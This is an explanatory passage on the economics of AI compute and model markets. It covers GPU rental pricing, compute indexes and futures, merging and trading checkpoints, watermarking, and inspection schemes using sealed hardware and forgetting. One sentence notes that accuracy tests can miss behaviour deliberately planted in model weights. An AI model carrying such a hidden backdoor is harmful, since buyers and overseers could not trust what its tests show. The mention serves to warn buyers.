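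Cheaper training also raises what the agent can afford to pay for data. Dataset A's accuracy gain is worth $2,400 to it, and dataset B's is worth $600 once it has A:

| Invented option | Price per hour | Hours | Cost of the run | Most it should pay for A | Most it should pay for B, if it has A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference chip, on demand | $2.00 | 150 | $300 | $2,100 | $300 |
| Reference chip, interruptible | $1.40 | 180 | $252 | $2,148 | $348 |
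| Slower chip, on demand | $2.00 | 187.5 | $375 | $2,025 | $225 |

The choice of chip hardly matters for A, but it changes the maximum price for B by more than half. Delay also matters, because A's gain brings in $400 a month, or about $13 a day. If the improvement goes out of date on the same day regardless of when it starts, accepting interruptions that delay it by four days costs more than the $48 saved.

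A third option is to reserve capacity for a fixed period, usually at a discount, and pay for it whether or not it is used. At a hypothetical $1.50 an hour, reserving one chip for a month of about 730 hours costs $1,095. Compared with an on-demand price of $2 an hour, the reservation saves money only if the buyer uses the chip for at least 548 hours. The invoice agent needs only 150 hours, so it would pay less on demand.

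A broker could reserve chips for long periods and resell the time in smaller pieces. *TokenBank* (2026) describes two studies of this business in cloud computing. Rogers and Cliff found that a broker could profit from the gap between long-term and short-term prices. Cartlidge and Clamp found that this profit disappeared when they corrected the accounting for reservations and included the other ways customers could buy. Like any other owner, the broker has to pay for the hours it fails to sell.

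### How a rental index works

An agent that has worked out its cost per reference hour still doesn't know whether the seller's price is fair, because providers and large customers mostly negotiate in private. Carmen Li, who runs the data company Silicon Data, said in a CME Group announcement (2026) that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same GPU capacity without knowing who got the better deal.

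Rental indexes are meant to fill this gap. Silicon Data collects prices from large cloud companies, smaller providers, data centres that host other firms' machines and the private rental market. It standardises them into an hourly price for each type of chip, which it publishes daily, according to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. It also publishes estimates of prices up to 36 months ahead.

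Standardising is difficult because the same chip can rent for different amounts depending on the region, the length of the contract and the network that connects it to other chips. The source of the prices is an even bigger problem. In August, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), raised concerns about it in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The CFTC noted that private deals seem to account for most of the money, but their prices are usually secret. Some indexes therefore rely partly or wholly on posted rates, which providers set themselves and can change at will. Any actual transactions in these indexes come from trading venues that a few participants dominate.

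That becomes a problem once people bet on the index. Suppose the index depends on a venue where only 5,000 GPU-hours are traded on the day that settles the bets. Buying all of them at ten cents above the going rate costs an extra $500. A trader whose bets cover 730,000 GPU-hours would gain $73,000 from the ten-cent rise. If the trader also controls the seller, the trader gets the $500 back. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has warned that related companies could trade with each other in this way to create an impression of demand. The wallets that paid themselves over x402 inflated the payment counts in a similar way.

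### The delayed futures market

Those bets would be futures, contracts that fix a price today for a later date. CME Group, which runs several large derivatives exchanges, announced in May 2026 that it would work with Silicon Data to launch futures on GPU rents. In August it set October 5 as the starting date, subject to regulatory review. One contract would be for the H100 and another for its successor, the B200. Each would cover a month's rent, or 730 GPU-hours.

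The contract would settle in cash, with no computing time delivered. If a buyer locked in $2.00 an hour and the index ended at $2.50, the seller would pay the buyer the $0.50 difference for each of 730 hours, or $365. If the index ended at $1.50, the buyer would pay the seller $365. An AI company could use the contract to protect itself against rising rents. GPU owners could use it to protect themselves against falling rents, as could lenders that accept GPUs as collateral, since the chips are worth less when rents fall.

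The CFTC published its request for comment ten days after CME's August announcement. It asked about the quality of the indexes, whether compute is uniform enough to trade as a commodity, and whether the biggest suppliers could move the price. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, as Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*.

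On September 21 the CFTC told CME that its contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended their review by 45 days, to November 9, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). The extension ruled out the October launch. A separate, general comment period closed on October 20 and drew more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

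In a letter of November 4, CME agreed to postpone the November deadline again, allowing a further 60 days of review, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. Trading can't begin before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), and the CFTC plans more meetings with the companies that compile the indexes.

The condition matters because CME has competitors. Intercontinental Exchange and Architect are developing contracts on other indexes (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). Nodal Exchange announced a plan in September with the start-up Compute Desk, which compiles its own index. Compute Desk's chief executive, Andrawes Bahou, has since warned the CFTC that indexes based on short-term rentals are easy to manipulate. His company would benefit if the CFTC agreed,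 but the argument holds for any index built on few transactions.

Supporters of futures have interests too. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts that depend on Silicon Data's index. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the CFTC that without an American market, trading might move offshore or scatter across many platforms. A futures market is hard to run without speculators like DRW, because every company that wants protection from rising rents needs somebody to take the other side of the trade. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* quotes the Berkeley law professor Frank Partnoy, who expects that people will inevitably use such a market to gamble on prices.

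Chips also go out of date quickly, with new generations arriving every 18 to 24 months. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that futures on the chips themselves are impractical because a chip could be obsolete by the delivery date. Cash settlement avoids the delivery problem, but CME's contracts would run up to three years ahead, and by then the rental price of an H100 may matter to few people. The paper proposes futures on tokens instead, which would bring back the problem of comparing one provider's tokens with another's.

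### Why futures prices can drift away from today's price

With a good that keeps, such as copper, traders can link today's price to the futures price. They borrow money, buy copper now, store it and deliver it when the contract ends. If storage costs nothing and holding the metal has no other advantage, the futures price should be

F = S × e^(rT)

where S is the spot price, r the yearly interest rate and T the time to delivery in years (*Pricing of commodity derivatives on processes with memory* (2017) gives the derivation). With a spot price of $2.00 and 5% interest, the six-month futures price is about $2.05. If it rose to $2.30, traders would buy the good, sell futures and collect the difference, until the gap closed.

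GPU-hours can't be stored, so nobody can buy them in December and deliver them in June. If the spot price is $2.00, the June price could be $1.50 when traders expect a wave of new chips, or $3.00 when they expect a shortage, and neither price would let anyone make a riskless profit by storing compute. Electricity has a similar problem. *On the spot-futures no-arbitrage relations in commodity markets* (Aïd, Campi and Lautier, 2015) shows that even where storage is limited, the futures price can still be understood as an expected future spot price, adjusted for risk. An agent shouldn't treat a futures price as a pure forecast, because it may include a payment to whoever takes on that risk.

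Prices for rentals of different lengths are still linked. Suppose a one-month rental costs $2.00 an hour and a two-month rental costs $1.90. The second month then costs $1.80 an hour, since the average of $2.00 and $1.80 is $1.90. A post on the forum of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, describes this way of deriving future prices. The method doesn't depend on storing computing power, because a two-month rental covers the same future hours as a one-month rental followed by a separate rental for the second month.

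*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a claim on a seller that might fail before delivering. A cheap two-month offer could therefore mean that rental prices are expected to fall, or that customers don't trust the provider to last two months.

### What a public price would change for an agent

A trusted index would let an agent that bids without human help recognise a bad offer. Its principal could allow it to pay up to 10% above the index, instead of setting a dollar limit that would soon be out of date. If the H100 index were $2.40 per reference hour, the limit would be $2.64. The agent would first have to adjust each offer for speed. A chip offered at $2.20 an hour that runs at 80% of the reference speed costs $2.75 per reference hour, so the agent should refuse it.

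If many agents adopt such a rule, sellers could learn to charge just under the limit, and anyone who pushed up the index would raise the price all of those agents were willing to pay. The principal should therefore keep a second limit based on the value of the job. For B, with A already bought, the whole training run must cost less than $600, regardless of the index.

Prices for future months would help the agent decide when to train, though training immediately is often better than waiting. If next month's rate were $1.80 instead of $2.00, delaying the run for dataset A would save $30 on compute but forgo $400 in accuracy gains.

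Futures might help more with the agent's everyday costs. A 25% rise in its $2,400 monthly running costs would wipe out its surplus. One contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or at most $1,460 of that spending at the invented $2 rate. The protection would be imperfect. *TokenBank* points out that a contract on model prices can stop matching an operator's bill if the operator switches models or serves fewer requests. The agent would also need enough cash to cover losses on the contract if GPU rental prices fell.

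### Auctions, posted prices and work that can wait

An agent that can run its job at any time before Friday is useful to a provider because it can fill hours that would otherwise go unused, but a flat price gives it no reason to do so. When capacity was tight, AI providers used to keep subscription prices fixed and impose usage limits or queues, according to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*. Many have recently moved to charging by use. Anthropic, for example, began moving business customers in April 2026 to a $20 fee per user plus a charge for each token. Charging by use discourages waste, but it shifts work to quiet hours only if the price is lower then.

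A combinatorial auction can take flexibility into account directly by letting buyers bid on packages and offer alternatives. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) gives the example of a bidder that prefers B200 chips but would accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money. Bidding on packages also protects a buyer that needs eight connected chips at once from winning only seven. Drexler and Miller's 1988 proposal to sell ten minutes of processing at some point before Friday was an early version of the same idea.

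For a $300 job, a posted price that changes every hour is probably good enough. The agent can set a maximum and start when the price drops below it, without working out what other buyers will do. An auction is more worthwhile for someone who needs thousands of chips for weeks, since a small improvement in the schedule can save a lot of money.

An auction could become more useful if many agents follow the same simple rule. Thousands of them might wait for the price to fall to $1.40 and then all start at once, so the provider would run out of chips and have to form a queue again. An auction would spread the agents over the night and give the earliest hours to those that lose most by waiting.

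## Pricing a trained model or part of one

A buyer can run a checkpoint as it is, merge it into its own model, or fine-tune it further. Fine-tuning it may take fewer steps than starting from a general model. Merging needs little compute but works only for some pairs of models, so a checkpoint valuable to one agent may be useless to another.

### When merging works

Merging is easiest when both models descend from the same base model. Each descendant then differs from the base by an update, ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ stands for the base's weights and W for the descendant's. To merge two descendants, an agent adds both updates to the base:

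merged weights = W₀ + a₁ΔW₁ + a₂ΔW₂

The numbers a₁ and a₂ set how much of each update to include. Combining updates this way usually works because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and mixtures of models with similar weights tend to perform well.

A seller can also offer the update by itself. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the base model unchanged and trains two small matrices whose product is the update. These matrices, called an adapter, take up far less space than the whole model. The buyer adds the adapter to its own copy of the base model.

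Models that started from different random weights are much harder to merge. The order of the units within each layer of a neural network is arbitrary, so swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the network's list of weights but not its outputs. The first unit in a layer might detect dates in one network and currency signs in another. Averaging the two networks' weights position by position would then spoil both detectors.

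*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) showed that some separately trained image classifiers can be merged by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Researchers measure success by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss among all mixtures of the two models minus the average loss of the originals. After reordering, the barrier between two such classifiers was zero. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) extends the method to larger groups by merging networks in pairs and then merging the results.

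Reordering alone is not enough for language models, because their internal coordinates can also be rotated or stretched without changing the output. The method in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) adjusts both models until their mixtures perform well. For two separately trained Pythia models with a billion parameters, this cut the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23, while an older matching method left it at 4.75. The barrier was much higher for two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters. The method requires both models to have compatible architectures and split text into tokens in the same way.

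A low barrier means only that the merged network is about as good as the originals, but a buyer wants something better. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) come closer to that in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*. They arrange the units so that the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible, then add the weights instead of averaging them. The result behaves roughly like both networks voting together, even if one was trained on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing. So far they have shown this only for small networks.

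Even when checkpoints share a base, merging them tends to bring modest gains. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested twelve public checkpoints for each of four base models on sixteen general benchmarks. Only a quarter of the checkpoints beat their own base. With the simple formula above, merges of two checkpoints beat the base about half the time. Merges of six or more always did, but the average gain was about 1% even with all twelve. General benchmarks may understate the value of checkpoints made for special tasks, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a merge will help.

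### Trading weights through a broker

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2023), in *Train ’n Trade*, made the founding proposal for a market in weights. Their agents trade through a broker that both sides trust and that has its own test data. One round works like this:

1. Each agent trains its model on its own data and sends the weights to the broker.
2. The broker aligns the seller's weights with the buyer's and tries different mixtures, (1 − α) × buyer's weights + α × seller's weights. It keeps the α that gives the lowest loss on its test data.
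3. The broker privately tells the buyer its gain from trade, for example its loss before the merge minus its loss afterwards. If there is no gain, the buyer drops out.
4. Otherwise, the buyer requests a quote, and each side puts a value on the seller's weights.
5. If the buyer's value is at least as high as the seller's, the broker sets a price between the two, passes on the payment and sends the buyer the merged weights.

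The trial merge, which Huang and colleagues call "try-before-purchase", avoids the inspection paradox because the buyer learns how the weights would affect its own model without seeing them.

The seller has a harder time naming a value, since a copy costs it nothing and it doesn't know what the buyer would pay. Huang and colleagues borrow a solution from the economist Roger Myerson. Let F(P) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most P. A seller that asks P then earns P × (1 − F(P)) on average. Raising the price slightly brings in more from buyers who stay, in proportion to 1 − F(P), but loses P from each buyer who leaves, in proportion to F′(P). At the best price the two effects cancel out:

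P = (1 − F(P)) / F′(P)

The broker tells the seller about the best mixtures and about the seller's own possible gain from the other agent's weights. The seller can use this information to estimate F. For linear models, Huang and colleagues prove that the information puts upper and lower limits on the buyer's gain.

The broker then applies the Nash bargaining solution, which sets the price *P* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the buyer values the weights at *b* and the seller at *s*, the product is (*b* − *P*) × (*P* − *s*), which is largest when *P* is halfway between the two valuations, at (*b* + *s*)/2. When both agents want each other's weights, one pays the other only the difference between the two prices.

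### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues first tested trading without payments. Two agents trained image classifiers. Agent A had all the examples for half of the classes and a tenth of the examples for the rest, and agent B had the reverse. They trained for 60 passes through their data and began trading whole models after the fifth. On TinyImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes, agent A's accuracy rose by 10.02 points compared with training alone, and agent B's by 15.93 points.

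| Accuracy of agents A and B | No trade | Fixed half-and-half mix | Broker chooses the mix | Broker aligns and chooses the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 68.50%, 72.97% | 81.98%, 81.98% | 84.64%, 84.64% | 86.96%, 86.96% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 71.14%, 70.56% | 70.35%, 67.85% | 78.31%, 78.31% | 79.90%, 79.90% |
| TinyImageNet | 21.67%, 15.89% | 19.95%, 19.33% | 31.28%, 31.30% | 31.69%, 31.82% |

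On TinyImageNet, alignment added only about half a point, while choosing the right mixture added more than eleven. Alignment probably mattered so little because the agents traded often enough to keep their models similar. A buyer merging a stranger's finished checkpoint just once can't rely on that similarity.

The broker needs good test data to choose the mixture well. In these experiments it had the full data for every class, so it could have trained a strong model itself. Huang and colleagues show that cooperating beats working alone, but they don't compare the traded models with one trained on both agents' combined data, so their results don't establish whether trading weights beats trading data.

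Agents can also trade parts of a model. In a five-layer network for handwritten digits, trading only the first two layers raised one agent's accuracy from about 71% to 79% and the other's from about 73% to 80%. Trading only the last two layers left both slightly worse off than if they had not traded. Trading the whole model helped most, raising both to 87%.

There is also a theoretical guarantee, for a case where one agent always leads and the other always buys from it. The number of rounds that suffices to bring the buyer's training close to a standstill is

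T = 2(L₀ − L\*) / (ηε² + 2δ)

Here L₀ − L\* is how far the buyer's loss starts above the minimum, η is the size of the training steps, ε is how small the slope of the loss must become, and δ is the smallest expected gain from any trade. Without trade, the formula has no δ term. If 2δ equals ηε², trade halves the number of rounds. The result assumes all parties draw their data from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover agents with different specialities.

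The evidence on prices is thinner. Huang and colleagues tested their pricing method only on simulated linear regressions, with a broker that knew the correct answer. The price of an agent's weights rose when its model was ahead and fell when it was behind, as it should. But the negotiated prices differed from the prices the agents would have agreed on if the seller had known exactly what the buyer would pay.

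The scheme depends on an honest broker, because a dishonest one could keep both models, misreport the gains or trade on what it learns. The broker's test data must also be free of errors and represent both agents' tasks. Huang and colleagues assume that alignment and privacy are solved, although attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from weights. Sending merged weights does not hide the seller's model either, because a buyer that knows α and its own weights can subtract its share and recover the seller's aligned weights.

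### Versions, menus and newer markets

As with datasets, a seller can offer cheaper, worse versions of a model. In *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (2018), a broker trains the best model it can, then adds random noise to it for customers who want to pay less. Customers choose from a menu of accuracy levels, each with its own price.

Prices must also prevent customers from combining cheap versions of a model into a better one for less than the better one costs. Averaging two copies with independent noise halves the variance of the noise, so if a version with variance 1 costs $500, a version with half that variance can cost at most $1,000. *Dealer* (2020) looks for the menu that earns the most under such rules. Its versions differ in how well they protect the privacy of the people whose data is used. According to *A Survey on Data Markets*, the broker uses only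 as much data for each version as it can afford to pay the owners for.

These menus assume that customers get the version they ordered. In *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the seller may deliver a worse model, and the buyer may pay to test it before accepting. The seller cheats less often when tests are more accurate or cheaper. Cheap, accurate tests help honest trade enough to benefit both sides. Hiding the order from the seller helps neither, because the buyer then tests less and the seller cheats more.

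Detecting small differences in accuracy takes a lot of testing. On 100 invoices, a model that errs on 4% makes four mistakes on average, and one that errs on 2.8% makes about three. The worse model could easily score better by chance. An accuracy test may also miss behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in the weights.

*LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a posted-price market for language-model adapters. A buyer looks for an adapter whose writing style resembles its own data and starts fine-tuning from it. The platform checks each seller's description of its adapter by generating text from hidden prompts, and pays a bonus for accurate descriptions. In tests with real adapters for two small base models, buyers needed an average of 366 training steps, 8.5% fewer than the 400 they needed when relying on sellers' own descriptions. In simulations, the market saved 72%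 of the cost of fine-tuning from the base model, but this figure is relative to having no market and relies on a formula for training costs. Shen and colleagues consider the smaller, measured saving the better evidence of practical benefit. They leave open who would fund the bonuses.

In their market, a checkpoint is worth the training cost it saves. For the invoice agent, that is at most $300, the cost of its own fine-tuning run. But a checkpoint can be worth far more if its seller trained it on data the buyer can't get, or can get only at a high price.

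### What the invoice agent should pay

Suppose, again using invented figures, that such a checkpoint would raise the invoice agent's accuracy by 1.2 points. At $3,000 a point, the improvement is worth $3,600 over six months.

The agent also has an outside option, meaning the best it can do if this deal fails. Suppose the owners of datasets A and B have joined forces and sell them only as a pair, for $1,500 plus $500. Training on both costs $300 and adds 1.0 point:

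$3,000 − $1,500 − $500 − $300 = $700

The agent would be $700 ahead without the checkpoint, so it should pay at most $3,600 − $700 = $2,900. Any merging and testing costs would lower this limit.

The ceiling depends as much on the alternatives as on the checkpoint. If B were available alone for $500, the agent could gain $1,000 from it, and the ceiling would drop to $2,600. If the pair became $500 cheaper, the ceiling would drop by $500. *TripleWin* (2025) therefore proposes pricing data and models together in a single market.

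The seller gives up nothing by selling one more copy. If both sides know this, know that the buyer will pay at most $2,900, and bargain as equals, they split that amount evenly and the price is $1,450.

A seller that doesn't know its customers' ceilings might instead post one price for everyone. Suppose it believes that they are spread evenly between $0 and $4,000. Then F(P) = P/4,000 and F′(P) = 1/4,000, so the formula for the best price becomes

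P = 4,000 − P, or P = $2,000

The invoice agent would accept, because $2,000 is still below its ceiling, but half of all potential buyers would not.

| | Even split | Posted price |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent pays | $1,450 | $2,000 |
| Invoice agent's gain over its outside option | $1,450 | $900 |
| Share of potential buyers served | All | Half |
| Seller's average income per potential buyer | $1,000 | $1,000 |

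The seller earns the same on average with a posted price or an even split, but buyers as a group do better under the even split. However, the even split works only if the seller or a broker can find out the most each buyer would pay, and every buyer has a reason to understate that amount. A posted price doesn't require this information, so it is more practical for a seller with many small customers.

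*Train ’n Trade* combines the two methods. The broker takes the seller's best posted price as the seller's own value and sets the price halfway between that and the buyer's ceiling. The invoice agent would pay ($2,900 + $2,000)/2 = $2,450, more than under either method alone. This suits the seller as long as the broker knows the buyer's ceiling.

### Depreciation, licences and resale

The $3,600 saving is based on six months of use at $600 a month. If a free model that was just as accurate came out after two months, the checkpoint would save only $1,200, less than even the lower price of $1,450. If there were a one-in-five chance of such a release at the end of each month, the expected saving would be about $2,200. Instead of buying, the agent could ask for a monthly licence at about $240, a sixth of $1,450, and cancel when something better appeared. The seller would then bear the risk and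 probably charge more for it.

Datasets can hold their value better than adapters. When a new base model comes out, the agent can fine-tune it on A and B for another $300, but an adapter made for the old base won't fit the new one. Shen and colleagues had to treat even two base models in use at the same time as separate markets because the adapters weren't interchangeable.

The licence also affects the price. Huang and colleagues argue that weights are easier to trade than data because whoever trains a model typically owns it. This doesn't fully hold for fine-tuned models, where the seller's rights also depend on the base model's terms. Shen and colleagues point out that someone who fine-tunes a proprietary model may have no right to resell the result, and their market assumes that everything on offer is legal to trade. An agent should check whether it may use the checkpoint commercially,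 merge it, and keep using the merged model after the licence ends. If it may not merge the checkpoint, the checkpoint is worth only what the agent gains by running it separately.

Resale is a bigger threat to the seller. Suppose the seller expects ten more customers at $2,000 each. If the invoice agent may resell its copy, it and the seller can undercut each other until the price is close to zero, since making another copy costs them nothing. The seller could lose $20,000 in later sales to gain $1,450 now. It will therefore forbid resale, charge far more for the right to resell, or keep the weights on its own servers and sell only the model's answers.

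A ban on resale is useful only if the seller can detect violations. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) proposes giving each licensee's copy a different hidden mark, so that a seller could trace a leak. Merging makes tracing harder because the merged model contains only part of the original. Li and Shen warn that easier merging could therefore make owners less willing to release their weights. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) proposes the more drastic defence of making released weights hard to merge. That would also put off honest buyers who want a checkpoint for merging.

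### Do free models leave room for a paid market?

Agents can already download many models for free, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. A free model can hurt a paid one's sales even if it performs worse. If the invoice agent found a free adapter that added 0.9 points at no further cost, its outside option would be worth $2,700, and its ceiling for the paid checkpoint would fall from $2,900 to $900.

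The best evidence against a paid market is that weights trained by others seem to add little to what a buyer can achieve alone. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 public adapters for one version of the language model Llama and tested them on 62 tasks. The base model's average score was 0.467. Training a new adapter on just 100 examples of the task raised it to 0.657, and merging that adapter with the best public ones raised it to 0.675. Merging it with adapters full of random numbers instead gave 0.672. Little of the extra gain came from what the public adapters had learned, so an agent with 100 good examples of its own would have had little reason to pay for them.

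The same experiments also support the best case for a paid market. When Liu and colleagues replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained on closely related tasks, merging helped more. The benefit shrank quickly as they removed the most relevant adapters. This suggests that a checkpoint for nearly the same task can be valuable even when hundreds of unrelated ones are not, and that free collections rarely contain the right one. A company with millions of labelled invoices has little reason to give its model away, and privacy rules may prevent it from selling the invoices themselves. Free base models even help such a company, because buyers and sellers who start from the same one can merge their updates without alignment.

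The case for a paid market is convincing only for specialised checkpoints. Slightly better general-purpose weights have to compete with every new free release. A seller with rare data can offer a checkpoint that isn't available for free to customers that use the same base model and do nearly the same work as the seller. But there may be few such customers, and they may well be the seller's competitors.

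## Letting a buyer inspect information without giving it away

The price limits discussed so far assume that a buyer can estimate what a dataset or checkpoint will do for it. The buyer usually has to see the information first, and then it no longer needs to pay for it. Arrow described this problem, the inspection paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Strong property rights would solve it, since the buyer would still need permission to use what it had seen. But Arrow doubted that any law could fully protect something so intangible. He thought buyers might instead judge information by the average value of similar information in the past.

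A buyer who knows only the average value of the data on offer can end up buying nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the datasets are worth $2,100 to the invoice agent, half are worth nothing, and the agent can't tell them apart. The average value is $1,050, so the agent will pay no more than that. Owners of good data want at least $1,500, perhaps because every copy they sell could leak to their other customers, so they leave. Only worthless data remains, and once the agent realises this, it stops buying. A sale at any price between $1,500 and $2,100 would have benefited both the agent and the owner of a good dataset. With these figures, trade in good data could survive only if at least five in seven datasets were good, which would raise the average value to at least $1,500.

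Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example, from George Akerlof's 1970 paper, is the used-car market, where sellers know about a car's faults and buyers don't.

### Samples, test scores and brokers

A sample requires little trust, as long as the seller can't pick the best examples. But it can give away much of the product. Liu and colleagues' adapters gained most of their accuracy from 100 examples, so an agent that received 100 free invoices might not need the rest.

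A test score gives away less, but the buyer has to believe it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The buyer still has to know which facts to ask the seller to prove. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, but the product is an elephant. Similarly, proof that a dataset's labels are correct wouldn't tell the invoice agent that all the invoices are in a language its customers don't use.

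A broker can avoid this by examining the whole dataset and testing it on the buyer's own model, similar to the trial merge of weights described earlier. Suppose the broker fine-tunes a copy of the invoice agent's model on each dataset and reports the gain. Each trial costs the agent $300. If the agent buys the data, it keeps the trained model, so it wastes money only on trials of worthless data. When half the datasets are good, the agent wastes an average of one trial for each good dataset it finds. It can then pay up to $1,800, enough to bring back the owners who want $1,500. Trade could continue even if only a third of the datasets were good. But both sides have to trust the broker, which sees all the data.

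### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area within a computer. The processor encrypts the area's memory so that not even the machine's operator should be able to read it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program inside, which a seller can check before sending any data. This is called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a benchmark in which language models ran at most about 7% slower with such protection on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

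Stephenson and colleagues propose letting the buyer's and seller's agents negotiate in a program running on sealed hardware. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller's agent reveals the information to it in full. If both accept a price, the program releases the payment and the information together. If either refuses, the program deletes everything, so the seller can safely reveal the information before being paid.

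The agents may misjudge prices, so the budget also caps the buyer's losses. In one example, inventions are worth up to 1 and the seller should get 60% of the value. The buyer's expected gain disappears when its agent's payment errors reach 0.4 without a cap, or 0.6 with one.

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for dishonest hardware providers. The parties can split a secret among machines from several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to reconstruct it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting any one breach and *C* the penalty for each provider if the group is caught. The colluders gain nothing on average from stealing a secret worth ω as long as

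ω ≤ k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical case with a 10% chance of detection and a $10,000 penalty, one machine can protect a secret worth about $1,100, two can protect one worth $4,700, and three can protect one worth $11,200. Dataset A could earn its owner $4,500 from five buyers, so it would need at least two machines.

### The Information Bazaar

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested inspection and forgetting in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. Sellers offered passages from 725 research papers about language models at fixed prices. Each buyer had a budget and one of 110 questions. Llama 2, an open model, had written each question from a "gold passage" that contained a satisfactory answer.

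A buyer posts its question, and sellers reply with prices and the full text of passages that might help. Software narrows the offers to three. A language model then reads these and decides which to buy. The simulation erases the rejected passages from the buyer's memory. The buyer can use the purchased passages to ask follow-up questions before it writes an answer.

To isolate the effect of inspection, Rahaman and colleagues offered three models a gold passage and two alternatives. In one version the models could read the passages, and in the other they saw only the paper and section titles. The table shows, in percentage points, how reading the text changed their choices. The published changes don't quite add up to zero.

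| Model | Gold passage only | Gold passage and others | Only other passages | No purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.2 | +1.4 | −14.8 | −6.9 |
| Llama 2 | +18.3 | −13.1 | −6.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +3.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 |

Inspection helped GPT-4 mainly by keeping it from buying the wrong passages. Without inspection, Llama 2 often bought the gold passage along with others, and its main improvement was that it stopped buying the extras.

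Rahaman and colleagues also gave buyers running on Llama 2 between $10 and $200 in market credits, with an average passage costing about $10. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs and tended to prefer those from buyers with larger budgets. When buyers spent the same amount, it preferred answers from those that could inspect passages, especially at high spending. Without inspection, quality stopped improving after about $50. In a check of 50 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with two human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

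Some of the models' choices were irrational. When offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both. When one rewording cost more, both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes. Llama 2 also tended not to buy very cheap passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality. The order of the offers affected all three models. Llama 2 tended to choose the last of three passages, while GPT-3.5 tended to pass over the first. The models often chose better when prompted to write out a debate between one character who wants the best information and another who guards the budget. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but a principal can easily test for them by shuffling the offers.

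The experiment is good evidence that reading before buying improves choices. It doesn't test whether sellers can rely on the buyer to forget, because the simulation enforces forgetting. The paper also proves that inspection never makes a buyer worse off, but the proof assumes that reading a passage can't make it less attractive. This assumption rules out the main benefit of inspection, which is finding out that something isn't worth buying.

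### Forgetting before the refund

Schlegel and Sun analyse forgetting with game theory, which normally assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. They add an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. Other players can see a player take the pill, and that player remembers taking it. The player can then no longer distinguish some situations they could otherwise tell apart, so they must act the same way in all of them.

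One illustration of Arrow's paradox is a spy who wants to sell a list of names to the KGB. The KGB pays through an intermediary, then checks the list. If it likes the list, the spy gets the money. If not, the KGB gets a refund, but only after taking a pill that makes it forget the list. For the invoice agent, this would mean putting $1,500 in escrow, reading the dataset, and deleting it if it wants a refund. The agent would then have no reason to reject good data to avoid paying, since it would lose data worth $2,100 to save $1,500.

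Forgetting can also help a seller. Suppose a customer values a service at the same amount today and tomorrow, anywhere between $0 and $1,000. If the seller remembers today's purchase, it will charge more tomorrow, so the customer has a reason not to buy today. In Schlegel and Sun's example, scaled to these amounts, the seller earns $450 on average with memory and $500 without it.

A software agent could inspect information for a buyer and then forget it. A language model that has only read a document forgets it once the text and any notes are deleted. But if the agent has trained on the data, it must also discard the new weights. The hard part is convincing the seller that no hidden copy remains, and Schlegel and Sun rely on sealed hardware for this.

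### Buying information about information

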